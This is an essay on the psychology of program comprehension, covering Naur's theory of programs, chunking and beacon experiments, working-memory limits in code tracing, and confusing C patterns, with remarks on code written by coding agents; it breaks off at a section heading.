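# The limits of human program comprehension, and the gap between readable and understood code

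## What is the difference between code that can be read and code that is understood?

Program comprehension is the process by which people infer the meaning of source code, and also the field that studies this process. People can fail to understand code even when it is perfectly legible. Source code is the text of a program in a language such as C or Python, which other programs (compilers and interpreters) turn into something a computer can run. Programmers divide it into functions, which are named pieces that take input, carry out a few steps and return a result. A system's codebase is all of its source code. Researchers have run experiments on comprehension since the 1970s, largely because programmers spend so much of their time working out what existing code does.

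Here is a function in C, without its original comments and with neutral names:

```c
float f(float a) {
    long n;
    float half = 0.5F * a;
    float g = a;
    n = *(long *) &g;
    n = 0x5f3759df - (n >> 1);
    g = *(float *) &n;
    g = g * (1.5F - half * g * g);
    return g;
}
```

Anyone who knows C can follow every step of this function and still have no idea what it is for. The function saves half of its input for later, then treats the input's 32 bits as a whole number. It shifts those bits one place to the right, which halves the whole number, and subtracts the result from a constant written in base 16. It then treats the new bits as a fractional number again, does one line of ordinary arithmetic and returns the answer. For an input of 0.15625, the subtraction produces bits that represent about 2.615, and the final arithmetic lowers that to about 2.525.

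It quickly approximates one divided by the square root of its input. The exact answer here is 2.530, so the error is 0.17%. The 1999 video game Quake III Arena used it for lighting, which requires many such calculations every second. The trick works because the bits of a fractional number, read as a whole number, approximate its logarithm, and halving and negating a logarithm gives the logarithm of the inverse square root. The last line of arithmetic improves the estimate with one round of Newton's method. Someone who knows enough mathematics might recognise that line, which would then act as what researchers call a beacon, a familiar feature that indicates what the surrounding code is for.

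Nobody knows precisely how the original value of the constant came about. Chris Lomont calculated the value that should give the best first guess, but it did slightly worse than the original once the last line had run. A numerical search then gave him a value that did slightly better than the original, and he ended by asking whether the original author had derived the constant or found it by trial and error. Greg Walsh came forward as the author in 2006, and mathematicians have since analysed the choice of constant completely.

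Tracing also does little to prevent surprises. The function relies on the type `long` occupying four bytes, but on many modern 64-bit systems it occupies eight, so compiling the unchanged code on a newer machine can break it.

Readable code is code that a competent programmer could follow statement by statement, whether or not anyone has done so. Code has been traced when at least one reader has followed its steps correctly. It is understood when some person or group can say what it does and why, predict its behaviour and change it safely. Readability is a property of the text, so code can remain readable after the people who understood it have forgotten how it works or changed jobs.

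An instruction can be easy to read even when the effect of removing it is hard to predict, and this gap has done real damage. In September 2006 the Debian project, which distributes a widely used version of Linux, removed two lines from its copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library. Both lines, which Schneier (2008) reproduces in *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux*, were the same instruction, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j)`, which mixes the contents of a buffer into a running digest. They had set off warnings in tools that look for memory used before anything has filled it. Removing them stopped the warnings but also crippled the step that supplied OpenSSL with randomness for making secret keys. Affected machines could produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size for SSH, the standard way of logging in to remote computers, and according to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008)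 nobody noticed for almost two years.

### Naur's theory of the program

The best-known account of this gap is *Programming as Theory Building*, in which the Danish computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, with the program text and documentation as by-products. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory in this sense can do certain things and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them.

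According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part of its text corresponds to something in the world that the program deals with, and why each part is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, she can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does and use that resemblance to fit the change in.

Naur's argument depends mostly on that ability to see resemblances. He held that people cannot reduce it to criteria, just as they cannot write down the rules by which they recognise a face or a tune. If so, no document can contain the whole theory. He added that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the correct behaviour, but that only someone with the theory can tell which ways extend the design and which merely patch it.

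His main case concerns a good compiler written by a group he calls A. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and A contracted to provide the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice. Several of B's major design proposals ignored facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. B proposed patches instead, which would have wrecked the compiler's structure. A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of A found that the original structure was still visible but that the additions had made it useless.

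Naur's other case is an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for years and diagnosed problems almost entirely from memory and the annotated code. Programmers at the sites that ran the system had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems the fault-finders solved easily.

Two anecdotes are weak evidence for a claim about what text can never convey. Nobody ran a comparison, and group B might have caught up with another year of study. The compiler story does show that capable, motivated people can have the relevant explanation in front of them and still design as if they didn't.

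Naur also described programs as living and dying. A program lives while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive it, a new team must rebuild the theory, which Naur called "strictly impossible" to do from the documentation alone. But he thought wholly dead programs should be rare, because a new team will nearly always know something of the old theory. An attempt at revival may then produce, at great expense, a theory that differs from the original and fits the program text badly. He advised discarding the text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

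### What a new team can recover

Many working programmers find this absurd. Goedecke, in *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, replies that engineers at large companies revive abandoned systems all the time, and that he has done it himself. He starts by understanding one flow through the program from end to end, then branches out, making careful changes as he goes. He also thinks the advice to start again is unworkable for a big system with users, because it has thousands of odd cases that nobody could reimplement from scratch. Successful rewrites replace the old system one piece at a time, so the team still has to be able to change it.

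Some of this disagreement is about size. Goedecke points out that GCC, a widely used compiler, grew from about 100,000 lines of code in 1987 to more than fourteen million in 2015. Lines of code are a crude measure, because programmers disagree about whether to count comments and blank lines, the same logic can take ten lines in one language and forty in another, and copied code adds lines without adding much to understand. A line count also gives the line with the mysterious constant in the function above the same weight as the line that declares `n`. But these problems can't account for a difference as large as GCC's. Goedecke says that everyone who works on a system that large relies on a theory that is partly wrong.

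Hartikainen (2026), in *In defense of understanding the theory of the program*, accepts nearly all of this but denies that it refutes Naur. A newcomer can build a mental model, an internal representation of what the program does and how its parts work together, but cannot recover the thinking that led the first team to write it that way, because the code never contained it. This seems right, and it narrows the dispute considerably, because new teams can form a theory of the program without recovering the original team's theory, which is the one Naur was talking about.

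Whether the difference matters depends on what maintenance requires. Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who invented literate programming (writing a program as an essay for human readers), agreed with Naur about theory building but thought better documentation could convey everything maintainers need. In *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, Miller quotes Knuth's objection and answers it with Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. A person could know every true statement about juggling and still drop the balls. That is true, but people do learn to juggle by practising, and Goedecke describes practice on the program itself.

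Practice is least likely to recover the reasons behind code. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996, after the software in its inertial reference system failed to convert a number from one format to another and shut the unit down. Engineers had earlier identified seven variables at risk of this error. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they were trying to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They had reasoned that the three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but for one of them they were wrong. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) notes that investigators found no direct reference to this reasoning in the source code, and that the quantity of documentation hid it from outside reviewers.

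The calculation that failed wasn't needed. It kept running after lift-off because of a requirement, more than ten years old, that let earlier Ariane rockets restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently, but the project kept the feature for commonality with the earlier rockets. A reader of the code could have seen that four variables were protected and three were not, but couldn't have told whether this was an oversight or a decision. The case is also a reason not to put too much faith in Naur's living teams, since the project partners had jointly decided to leave the three variables unprotected and knew why.

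### Code with no author to ask

Naur assumed that somebody once had the theory. Machines now write code too, in two main ways. One is program search, in which a computer generates many candidate programs and keeps those that best fit some examples or pass some test. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes many small Python programs that might explain an agent's observed behaviour. Its designers chose Python partly for its readability. The other is the coding agent, which Monperrus defines in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and produces or modifies source code to carry it out. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model calls a tool, gets the output back, and continues until it judges the task complete.

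A system built this way may never have had a team that possessed its theory. In Naur's terms, it would be dead on delivery, however well it ran. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that because coding agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to live outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect, run and verify it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) is closer to Knuth and relies on well-composed natural language. Both papers propose where the theory should go, but the agents' need for it in the text is no evidence that it gets there. Anyone can inspect, run and verify code containing `0x5f3759df` without learning the theory behind it. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, takes Naur's theory to be an understanding that a team shares, and warns that AI can generate code faster than developers can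 read or understand it. The resulting shortfall in understanding is now called cognitive debt.

### Understood for what?

Code can be understood to different degrees. In *Source Code Comprehension*, Wyrich (2023) noticed that after nearly fifty years of experiments hardly any study had defined what it was measuring, and proposed defining comprehension as a person's "intentional act and degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code". One judges the degree by comparing the person's mental model with reality, in light of what that person is trying to do. The meaning includes at least what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended.

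By this definition, whether someone understands the square-root function depends on what they need to do with it. A game programmer who only calls it understands it well enough if she knows that it returns an inverse square root to within a fraction of a percent. A colleague moving it to a 64-bit machine has to know about the width of `long`. Someone adapting it to 64-bit fractional numbers needs to understand the mathematics behind the constant, which is easy to get slightly wrong. Lomont published a value for that case, and Matthew Robertson later corrected it.

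Partial understanding is therefore not a failing in itself, which is much of Goedecke's point. But it is risky, because readers have to decide which parts of a program are relevant before they understand it. In a 1987 study that Wyrich describes, programmers who systematically traced how data moved between a program's routines did better at modifying it than those who read only what seemed to matter for the task. The few studies that have compared common measures of comprehension mostly found that the measures don't correlate, so a claim that someone understands a program means little without a stated purpose and test. Wyrich's definition covers only people, and he left open when a machine could count as understanding code.

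Suppose that coding agents have written a system of a million lines. Each function may be easier to follow than the one above, but no person has read them all, and there is no programmer like Greg Walsh who can explain a constant. Someone will still have to decide whether to run a hospital or a bank on the system, and whether next month's change is safe. To decide, they need to know what people can vouch for in the system and on what grounds.

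## How do programmers turn code into a mental model?

Nobody remembers a program of any size word for word. Readers replace its text, a piece at a time, with descriptions of what each piece does. Here is another short C function with neutral names:

```c
void f(int a[], int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n - 1; i++) {
        for (int j = 0; j < n - 1 - i; j++) {
            if (a[j] > a[j + 1]) {
                int t = a[j];
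                a[j] = a[j + 1];
                a[j + 1] = t;
            }
        }
    }
}
```

A reader begins with the symbols. `a` is a list of whole numbers, `n` is its length, and `a[j + 1]` is the item just after `a[j]`. The three innermost statements copy `a[j]` into `t`, `a[j + 1]` into `a[j]`, and `t` into `a[j + 1]`. If the two items were 7 and 3, they are now 3 and 7. An experienced programmer sees these three statements as a single swap and can forget about `t`. Psychologists call this a chunk, meaning several items that a person remembers and handles as one unit.

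The `if` runs the swap only when the left-hand item is larger, so the next chunk is "put these two neighbours in order". The inner loop does this all the way along the list. It turns 7, 3, 5 into 3, 7, 5 and then 3, 5, 7, moving the largest number to the end. The outer loop repeats the pass, stopping one place earlier each time, until the whole list is in order. The reader can now think of the function as "sort, smallest first" and use that label as one chunk of a larger program, such as one that prints exam results.

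### Building up from the statements

Chunking is central to Shneiderman and Mayer's (1979) theory of how people write, read and change programs, presented in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*. They divided a programmer's long-term knowledge into syntactic knowledge of one language's arbitrary details, such as where the semicolons go, and semantic knowledge of ideas that carry over between languages, from what it means to store a value to how to sort a list. Readers use both to build a layered account of the program in working memory, the small, short-lived store in which people hold and manipulate information. Once they have this account, they can explain the program or rewrite it in another language without remembering its wording. They can also have only some of the layers, so a person may know that a program sorts records without knowing how, or follow every detail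 without seeing the overall pattern.

The theory came partly out of a memory experiment. Seventy-nine people, from non-programmers to experienced professionals, tried to memorise two FORTRAN programs of about 20 statements each, one with its lines shuffled. The non-programmers did about equally badly on both. The professionals did very well on the working program and poorly on the shuffled one. They often made mistakes that left the program's behaviour the same, such as changing a variable's name throughout or reversing two statements. They seem to have remembered what the program did and written new code to match.

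McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, ran a more detailed version with 24 beginners, 23 people who had just finished a first course in the language ALGOL W, and six experts who taught it. Half of each group saw a working 31-line program and the other half saw the same lines in random order. In each of five rounds, they studied the lines for two minutes and then had three minutes to write down what they could remember. Experts recalled significantly more of the working program than beginners did, but not of the scrambled one. The gap grew with each round, whereas it had shrunk in similar studies of chess and Go.

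The program happened to contain a three-line swap. After the last round, two of the three experts who had seen the working version reproduced the swap's middle line, compared with one of the twelve intermediates and none of the beginners. But only one expert reproduced the line before it, and only one the line after it, which would be surprising if they remembered the swap as a unit. The scoring may explain this, since it counted only word-for-word matches, and someone rebuilding a swap from its meaning could easily write it differently. Three experts is also a very small group to draw conclusions from.

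In a second experiment, McKeithen and colleagues had 22 people learn 21 of the language's reserved words and recall them repeatedly, assuming that people finish recalling one chunk before they start the next. The experts grouped the words in similar ways, according to how the words work in programs. One beginner recalled the sequence TRUE, IS, REAL, THEN, FALSE, apparently having made up a story to link the words.

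Recall measures understanding only indirectly, but Shneiderman and Mayer had some evidence that the two go together. They gave two groups of 30 students a 26-line program to modify and then memorise. One group's copy opened with five lines of comments on the program's overall purpose, while the other's had comments throughout, each explaining a line or two. The students with the overall description did better at both tasks. This fits the theory well, because readers can use a description of the purpose to label a large chunk, whereas a comment that restates a line doesn't help them group it with others.

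How a program is divided matters too. In another of their experiments, 30 students each read one of three versions of a program and took a comprehension test. The average score was 89.5 out of 100 for the version with subroutines (separate, reusable pieces) that had clear jobs, 77.3 for the undivided version, and 67.9 for the version with subroutines that split the program arbitrarily. These differences were not quite statistically significant, and they disappeared when 39 other students repeated the experiment in a different machine's language. The researchers attributed this to the second class's lack of practice with subroutines, which is plausible, though such explanations are easy to find afterwards.

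### Guessing the purpose first

Readers can also work from the top down, starting with a guess about what the code does and checking it against the details. Suppose someone opens a function in a file called `exam_results.c` and guesses that it sorts the marks, highest first. She looks for evidence and finds a swap inside a loop, a typical beacon for sorting. But functions that reverse or shuffle a list also swap items inside loops, so she keeps reading. The function compares the values of neighbouring items, which reversing and shuffling don't require, so it does sort. However, the `>` sign means that larger numbers move to the right, so the marks come out lowest first, the opposite of what she would have believed if she had stopped at the swap.

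Ruven Brooks proposed in 1983 that all program comprehension works by forming and refining hypotheses. According to O'Brien's *Software Comprehension* (2003), the reader starts with a vague hypothesis, often suggested by the program's name alone, and breaks it into more specific ones until they are specific enough to check against the code. A hypothesis can fail because the reader can't find code that would confirm it, because the same code fits two hypotheses, or because some code remains that no hypothesis explains. Brooks thought readers were reconstructing the knowledge the original developers had used to turn a real-world problem into a program. Naur would have agreed that readers need to recover this knowledge, but not that they could recover it from the text alone.

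Brooks introduced the term "beacon", and Susan Wiedenbeck's experiments in the mid-1980s linked recognizing beacons to experience. But researchers had usually chosen the beacons by intuition. In *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) tried to find out which lines readers actually rely on. The code they used was a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search.

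Forty-five programmers rated how likely individual lines were to come from a binary search, and the novices hardly distinguished between the lines. In a second experiment, 30 people had to say which of three programs each line came from. The advanced programmers were right about as often as the intermediates (66% versus 63%) but answered significantly faster. Finally, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 19 people reading a whole program. Experienced readers concentrated on the important areas, while beginners spread their attention more evenly.

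The most telling line in the ratings was the function's heading, which contained the word `binarysearch`, so people could recognise it with almost no knowledge of algorithms. Crosby and colleagues also remarked that comparisons look easy to understand but that people struggle to remember their direction, which is the detail the exam marks depended on.

### What the reader ends up with

These accounts leave open how programmers organise a mental model. They may organise it by the structure of the text, such as its loops and branches, or by plans, which are stereotyped ways of achieving a programming goal that experienced programmers know and expect. To calculate an average, for example, a program usually sets a total to zero, adds each number to it in a loop, and then divides by the count. Only the addition happens inside the loop, so a reader who groups code by its loops and branches will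 separate it from the other steps, while a reader who recognises the averaging plan will group all three together.

Pennington (1986), in *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs*, used this difference to test the two possibilities on 80 professional programmers with an average of about ten years' experience. They studied eight short programs, then said whether particular lines had appeared in them. People recognise an item faster just after seeing another that they store close to it in memory. The programmers recognised a line faster when the previous line came from the same block of text than when the two lines only belonged to the same plan. They also answered questions about the order of operations faster and more accurately than questions about what the program was for.

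Pennington concluded that readers first build an account of the program's steps and their order, which later writers call a program model. They later build a situation model, which describes what the program does in real-world terms. Subtracting one number from another, for instance, might become "reducing the stock by the number of items sold".

Pennington brought back 40 of the programmers, the best and worst quarters of the original group, to see whether this held for something closer to real work. She gave them a 200-line program that allocated space for cables in a building. After studying it, they again knew most about the order of operations. After modifying it, they knew more about its purpose and how data moved through it, and apparently less about the order of operations. The change was larger among those she had asked to think aloud, so it can't have come only from spending longer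 with the program.

The best readers kept moving between the two models. When they had worked out a procedure, they asked what it meant for the cables, and if the answer made no sense, they went back to find their mistake. The worst readers stuck to one model. Some followed the listing in great detail but rarely asked why the program did anything. Others jumped from a variable name or a single operation to a conclusion about the building, which led to many errors and, in a few cases, "rather fanciful stories". All of these readers were experienced professionals, so experience doesn't guarantee the habit of checking.

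Stanley Letovsky studied the same process by recording what professionals said while they worked. His *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987) describes them asking questions and making conjectures about what something is, how the program achieves a goal, or why a piece of code is there. In his theory, the finished model contains the program's goals, its actual operations, and links between them. Some links may be missing, and he used the term "dangling purpose" for code whose purpose the reader hasn't found, such as the constant in the square-root function. Letovsky thought readers were opportunists who worked upwards or downwards depending on which seemed likely to teach them more.

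von Mayrhauser and Vans, in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, took this further in 1995 with an integrated model. It combines Pennington's program and situation models with a top-down process and a store of knowledge that all three share. A programmer may be tracing statements, recognise a beacon for sorting, and switch to looking for the rest of a sorting routine. If she then meets code that she can't place, she goes back to tracing. Whatever she learned in one mode remains available in the others.

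The models conflict less than they seem to, largely because they describe different readers. Brooks's reader already knows the kind of problem the program solves, while Pennington's is meeting unfamiliar code. Siegmund, in *Program Comprehension*, describes a study by Shaft and Vessey in which programmers stated hypotheses when they knew a program's subject and made inferences from the code when they didn't. She adds that people generally work top-down where they can, because it is more efficient than going through the statements. Still, Brooks's claim that hypotheses drive all comprehension looks too strong, because it is hard to reconcile with Pennington's results and with von Mayrhauser and Vans's observations of programmers changing direction.

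A more serious problem is that most of the experiments used small programs. When von Mayrhauser and Vans surveyed them, they counted only one on code of more than 40,000 lines and two on code of between 900 and 40,000 lines. The large study is the best support for the integrated model, but its researchers watched people work and did not test a prediction. Better experiments are also hard to design. Siegmund and her colleagues found 39 factors that can influence a comprehension experiment, such as the programming language and the participants' motivation. She calculated that testing every combination of these factors, with only two levels of each and five people per combination, would take about 2.7 trillion participants. Researchers therefore have to choose between controlled experiments on toy programs and looser observations of real ones.

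### Code that breaks the pattern

If experts read by recognising plans, they should struggle with a correct program that doesn't use them. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich argued that experts know both plans and "rules of programming discourse", the conventions for combining plans into programs. One rule is that a variable's name should reflect what it does. Another is that a piece of code shouldn't do two jobs at once in a way that isn't obvious.

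An earlier experiment shows how badly readers can do when a program breaks that last rule. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, asked students with at least two semesters of programming experience to fill in the missing line of a short program, without telling them what the program was for. Each student's program read numbers until it reached 99999, then printed the average of the others. The ordinary version started its total at 0 and used an `if` to keep 99999 out. The odd version added 99999 to the total along with the other numbers, and offset this by starting the total at −99999.

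The missing line set the starting value of the count, which had to be 0 in the ordinary version and −1 in the odd one, because the odd version also counted 99999. If the numbers are 4, 8 and 99999, the odd version ends with a total of 12 and a count of 2, and prints 6. If its count started at 0, the program would print 4.

Of the 47 students who had the ordinary version, 37 filled in the line correctly, compared with three of the 44 who had the odd version. Those three took about four minutes on average, while the students who got the ordinary version right took about two and a quarter. The 41 who got the odd version wrong took less than two and a half minutes, as one would expect if they had mistaken it for the usual averaging program.

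This experiment had no novices, so it can't show that experts lose their advantage over them. Soloway and Ehrlich did compare the two groups in 1984. According to O'Brien, experts did better than novices on programs that followed the usual plans but fell to near the novices' level on programs that didn't. The results for scrambled programs look similar, but they are weaker evidence because a scrambled program doesn't work and has nothing to understand. The odd averaging program, by contrast, had a right answer that any of the students could have found by trying it on a few numbers.

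Three studies summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of comprehension studies complicate the idea that expertise consists of knowing plans. Vessey found in 1987 that experts were better than novices at reproducing programs, but that the experts' knowledge varied widely and didn't follow standard scripts. Davies found in 1990 that programmers with experience of program design used plans to locate bugs, and suggested that plans might come from training in design rather than from expertise itself. Vihmalo and Vihmalo found in 1988 that experts who didn't know a programming language well made up for it with their knowledge of the program's subject and of that type of program.

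Experts lose their advantage when they read a short program that breaks a convention fairly quickly, but nobody has shown that the loss lasts. They can still trace the code by hand, and they know more about what programs are usually for. But they can't rely on the convention as a shortcut, which could mean much more work on a long program. They may also not notice that the shortcut has failed, as most of the students given the odd version apparently didn't.

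### Names that help and names that deceive

Names are beacons that are easy to add to a program and just as easy to get wrong. A computer runs the sorting function the same way whether it is called `f`, `sort_marks` or `delete_marks`, so the program can work correctly even when the name is wrong.

Good names seem to help programmers understand code. Shneiderman and Mayer gave 29 students a program with meaningful variable names and 26 others the same program without them, and the first group did significantly better on a comprehension test. The programmers in the study by Crosby and colleagues thought `mid := (high + low) div 2` was more typical of a binary search than `m := (x + y) div 2`, which does the same arithmetic. The advanced programmers rated the single-letter version lower than the intermediates did, perhaps because they knew how many other programs calculate the midpoint of two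 numbers.

It is less clear how much names matter to experienced readers. In a 1994 study by Teasley, also summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix*, nonsense names made it harder for novices to work out what a program was for, but didn't affect their grasp of its details. Experienced programmers did equally well with nonsense and meaningful names. But *Code Beacons and the Cognitive Anchors of Code Comprehension* reports that a 2006 study by Lawrie and colleagues found that single letters significantly hindered comprehension, while standard abbreviations such as `cnt` for "count" worked as well as full words for experienced programmers. The two studies may both be right if experienced readers need meaningful names only when the code lacks other beacons, such as a swap.

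A misleading name may well be worse than a meaningless one. A programmer who sees a function called `f` has to read it to find out what it does. If the function is called `sort_highest_first`, she starts with a hypothesis, and a swap in its loop will seem to confirm it even if the name is wrong.

In 1991, Wiedenbeck tested the effect of false beacons, which are features of code that suggest the wrong purpose. She gave novice and advanced programmers code with or without a false beacon, then asked them to describe what the program did, rate their confidence and recall the text. The false beacons tended to mislead them about the program's purpose. In other experiments in the same series, she found that advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did, and that beacons reduced how much study and mental simulation readers needed. Experience may therefore make programmers easier to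 mislead with false beacons, because they stop reading sooner.

### Code that no person wrote

None of these experiments used machine-written code, so applying their results to it requires some inference, and much depends on how the machine produced the code. Coding agents use language models that learn to program largely from code people wrote, so their code tends to have conventional names and familiar plans, and an experienced programmer can read it top-down.

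Beacons make code quicker to read, but they are reliable only if code that contains them usually has the purpose they suggest. Programmers learn to associate a beacon with a purpose from code whose authors mostly meant what they wrote. A language model might reproduce the familiar look of a sorting routine more reliably than the right comparison. If so, readers will confirm guesses they should have dropped, most often in the code that looks most ordinary. People would have to measure how often this happens with any given model.

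Program search need not follow human conventions. A search that scores programs only on their output will score the ordinary averaging program and the odd one equally, since both print the same answers. If it also gives shorter programs a higher score, it will pick the odd one, which had fewer lines and less nesting, as Soloway and colleagues pointed out. The odd program should even have been easier to understand, according to the standard complexity measures of the time.

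Someone reading code like this has to trace it, form her own chunks and name them. Once she has worked out why a total starts at −99999, she will recognise the trick the next time. But a search may find a different trick for every function, and then very little of what she learns from one will help her with the next.

Designers can avoid some of this by restricting what a search may produce. If a language model writes the candidate programs, as in the system described earlier for explaining an agent's behaviour, the winning program is likely to contain names and plans that a person would recognise. But the search still selects programs by how well they fit the behaviour, and a program can fit very well even if one of its variables has the wrong name.

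## How much of a program can one person hold in mind?

A reader who doesn't recognise what a piece of code is for has to trace it, and while she traces she has to remember the values it has produced so far. This short Python program is harder to follow in one's head than it looks. It is modelled on one by Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*:

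```python
def g(a, b, c):
    return b - c + a

c = 2 + 5
b = 9 - c
print(g(c, b, g(4, 6, b)))
```

`c` is 7, so `b` is 2. The last line calls `g` with three inputs, but the third is itself a call to `g`, so the reader has to put the outer call aside. The function has its own variables, also named `a`, `b` and `c`. In the inner call `a` is 4, `b` is 6 and `c` is 2, which gives 6 − 2 + 4, or 8. Back in the outer call, `a` is 7, `b` is 2 and `c` is 8, so the program prints 2 − 8 + 7, which is 1.

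Halfway through the inner call, the reader has to remember two values for `b`, two for `c` and one for `a`, as well as where the result goes. If she uses 7 for `c` there instead of 2, she gets 6, which looks as reasonable as the correct answer, 1.

### Seven chunks or four

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven chunks in short-term memory. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, he cautiously asked whether it was more than a coincidence that people could also tell apart about seven categories in a different kind of task. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks.

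Psychologists still disagree about how working memory is limited. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two camps. One thinks people have about four slots and lose whatever doesn't fit. The other thinks people can store any number of items, but less precisely as the number grows. On either view, a reader with more variables to remember will make more mistakes.

Chunks have no fixed length, so a limit on chunks doesn't translate into a fixed number of lines of code. *Which brain mechanism cannot count beyond four?* (2001), a commentary on Cowan's article, defines chunks as collections of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker ones to other chunks. An expert may hold a whole sorting function as one chunk.

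Suppose a reader could always combine four chunks into one. Four lines would make one chunk, sixteen lines a larger one, and after ten rounds a single chunk would cover 1,048,576 lines. So a limit of four chunks doesn't by itself stop anyone from understanding a million lines. But the reader would have the labels of only about four chunks in mind at once, and would need long-term memory or notes for everything underneath them. Each label also leaves something out. For example, "Sort, smallest first" omits what happens to two equal items, which the reader would need to know if another part of the program depends on it.

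### What people forget when they trace

Crichton and colleagues measured how many values people can keep track of. They recruited people online who could pass a short test of tracing Python, and told them not to write anything down. In the first experiment, 15 people saw ten statements such as `x = 4` for two seconds each, then had to give the value of every variable in a random order. On average they got 6.5 right when the names were single letters and 7.2 when the names were common nouns, a difference that could easily be chance.

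The researchers had expected about five, based on earlier experiments with pairs of words, and thought people did better because nothing distracted them before they had to answer. Scores also varied widely. Five of the 15 people averaged nine or more with both kinds of name, though nobody could check that they had followed the rule about notes. Remembering seven pairs isn't strong evidence against Cowan's limit of four chunks, since people may have grouped some pairs together.

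In the second experiment, people traced an 11-line program one line at a time and couldn't look back. Each line created a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones. The 14 people whose results counted reached line 7.9 on average. Crichton and colleagues estimated from this that they could hold about six variables while doing arithmetic. This wasn't significantly fewer than in the first experiment, but the two tasks differed enough that the comparison is rough.

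The researchers could explain 53 of the 101 wrong answers as swaps, in which someone used one variable's value in place of another's, and classed the other 48 as calculation errors. For example, if `x` is 7, `t` is 6 and `b` is 13, someone who says that `x - b` is 1 has probably used the value of `t` instead of `b`. The typical swap came at line 7 and the typical calculation error at about line 3 or 4. Some of that difference may come from the method, because a longer program has more values, so a calculation error is more likely to look like a swap by accident.

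Better evidence for swaps comes from outside programming. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) showed people lists of two to eight words, each word in its own frame on a screen, then pointed to a frame and asked which word had been there. People made more mistakes with longer lists, nearly always by picking another word from the same list rather than a new one. They remembered the words but lost track of where each belonged. Oberauer concluded that working memory limits how many such links people can maintain. A variable and its value are linked in the same temporary way, so a reader may remember every number in a program and still give the wrong value for a variable.

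People can usually see the whole program, so in the third experiment the researchers displayed all of it but blurred each expression until the cursor was over it. People could trace from the top down, like a computer, or start at the last line and look up each value when they needed it. They worked backwards in 55% of trials, and nine of the 12 people used the same approach at least 70% of the time. Those who worked backwards returned to each line 1.37 more times on average, mostly to lines that combined other variables.

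The researchers treated these return visits as failures of memory. That is reasonable when someone has forgotten the second half of a sum, but a person who can easily look again may not have tried to remember it. People also chose their own approach, so those who worked backwards may have differed from the rest in other ways. The fourth experiment split the programs into functions and showed one function at a time. People again divided about evenly between the two approaches, but this time neither group revisited significantly more often. Many seemed to click through the functions in no particular order, remember what they could, and put it together at the end.

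These programs had no loops, no variables that changed and no purpose a reader could recognise, so the results apply best to code that a reader can't chunk. Such code may not be rare. Crichton and colleagues found that some functions that come with Python would need a reader to keep track of up to 18 variables at once. They recommend defining variables close to where the program uses them. Their first two experiments support this, but in the third, the distance between definition and use made no significant difference.

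### Four lines can be enough

Readers also get code wrong when there is very little to remember. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) studied "atoms of confusion", tiny patterns that lead programmers to expect the wrong result. They took candidates from programs known to be confusing, including entries to a contest for unreadable C. One candidate is `int V1 = 013;`, which sets `V1` to 11 because a leading zero in C means the number is in base 8.

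Researchers wrote pairs of snippets, averaging four lines, that did the same thing with and without a pattern suspected of confusing readers. They asked 73 people to work out what each snippet would print. Of the 19 patterns tested, 15 caused significantly more errors than their plainer equivalents. According to *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018), these 15 patterns appear about once every 23 lines in 14 popular C and C++ projects. At that rate, a million lines would contain more than 43,000 of them, although most readers will understand most of them correctly.

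A reader who thinks that 013 means 13 has the wrong rule, and more memory wouldn't help her. To find out why people made such mistakes, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, asked five students and nine professionals to talk through eight snippets each. The participants made 17 errors, 14 of them by students, and seven of the errors were partly or wholly due to something other than the confusing pattern in the snippet. One professional with 39 years of programming experience correctly worked out that `V1` was 2 and `V2` was 1, then gave the output in the wrong order. This looks much like the swaps in the tracing experiments.

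Some people also got the right answer for the wrong reason. One programmer believed that C gives "and" and "or" equal priority and reads them from left to right, when it gives "and" higher priority. He still got `0 && 1 || 2` right, because both rules make it true, but his rule would wrongly make `2 || 1 && 0` false. Many comprehension experiments score only the output, so they can count someone like this as having understood.

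### What brain scans can show

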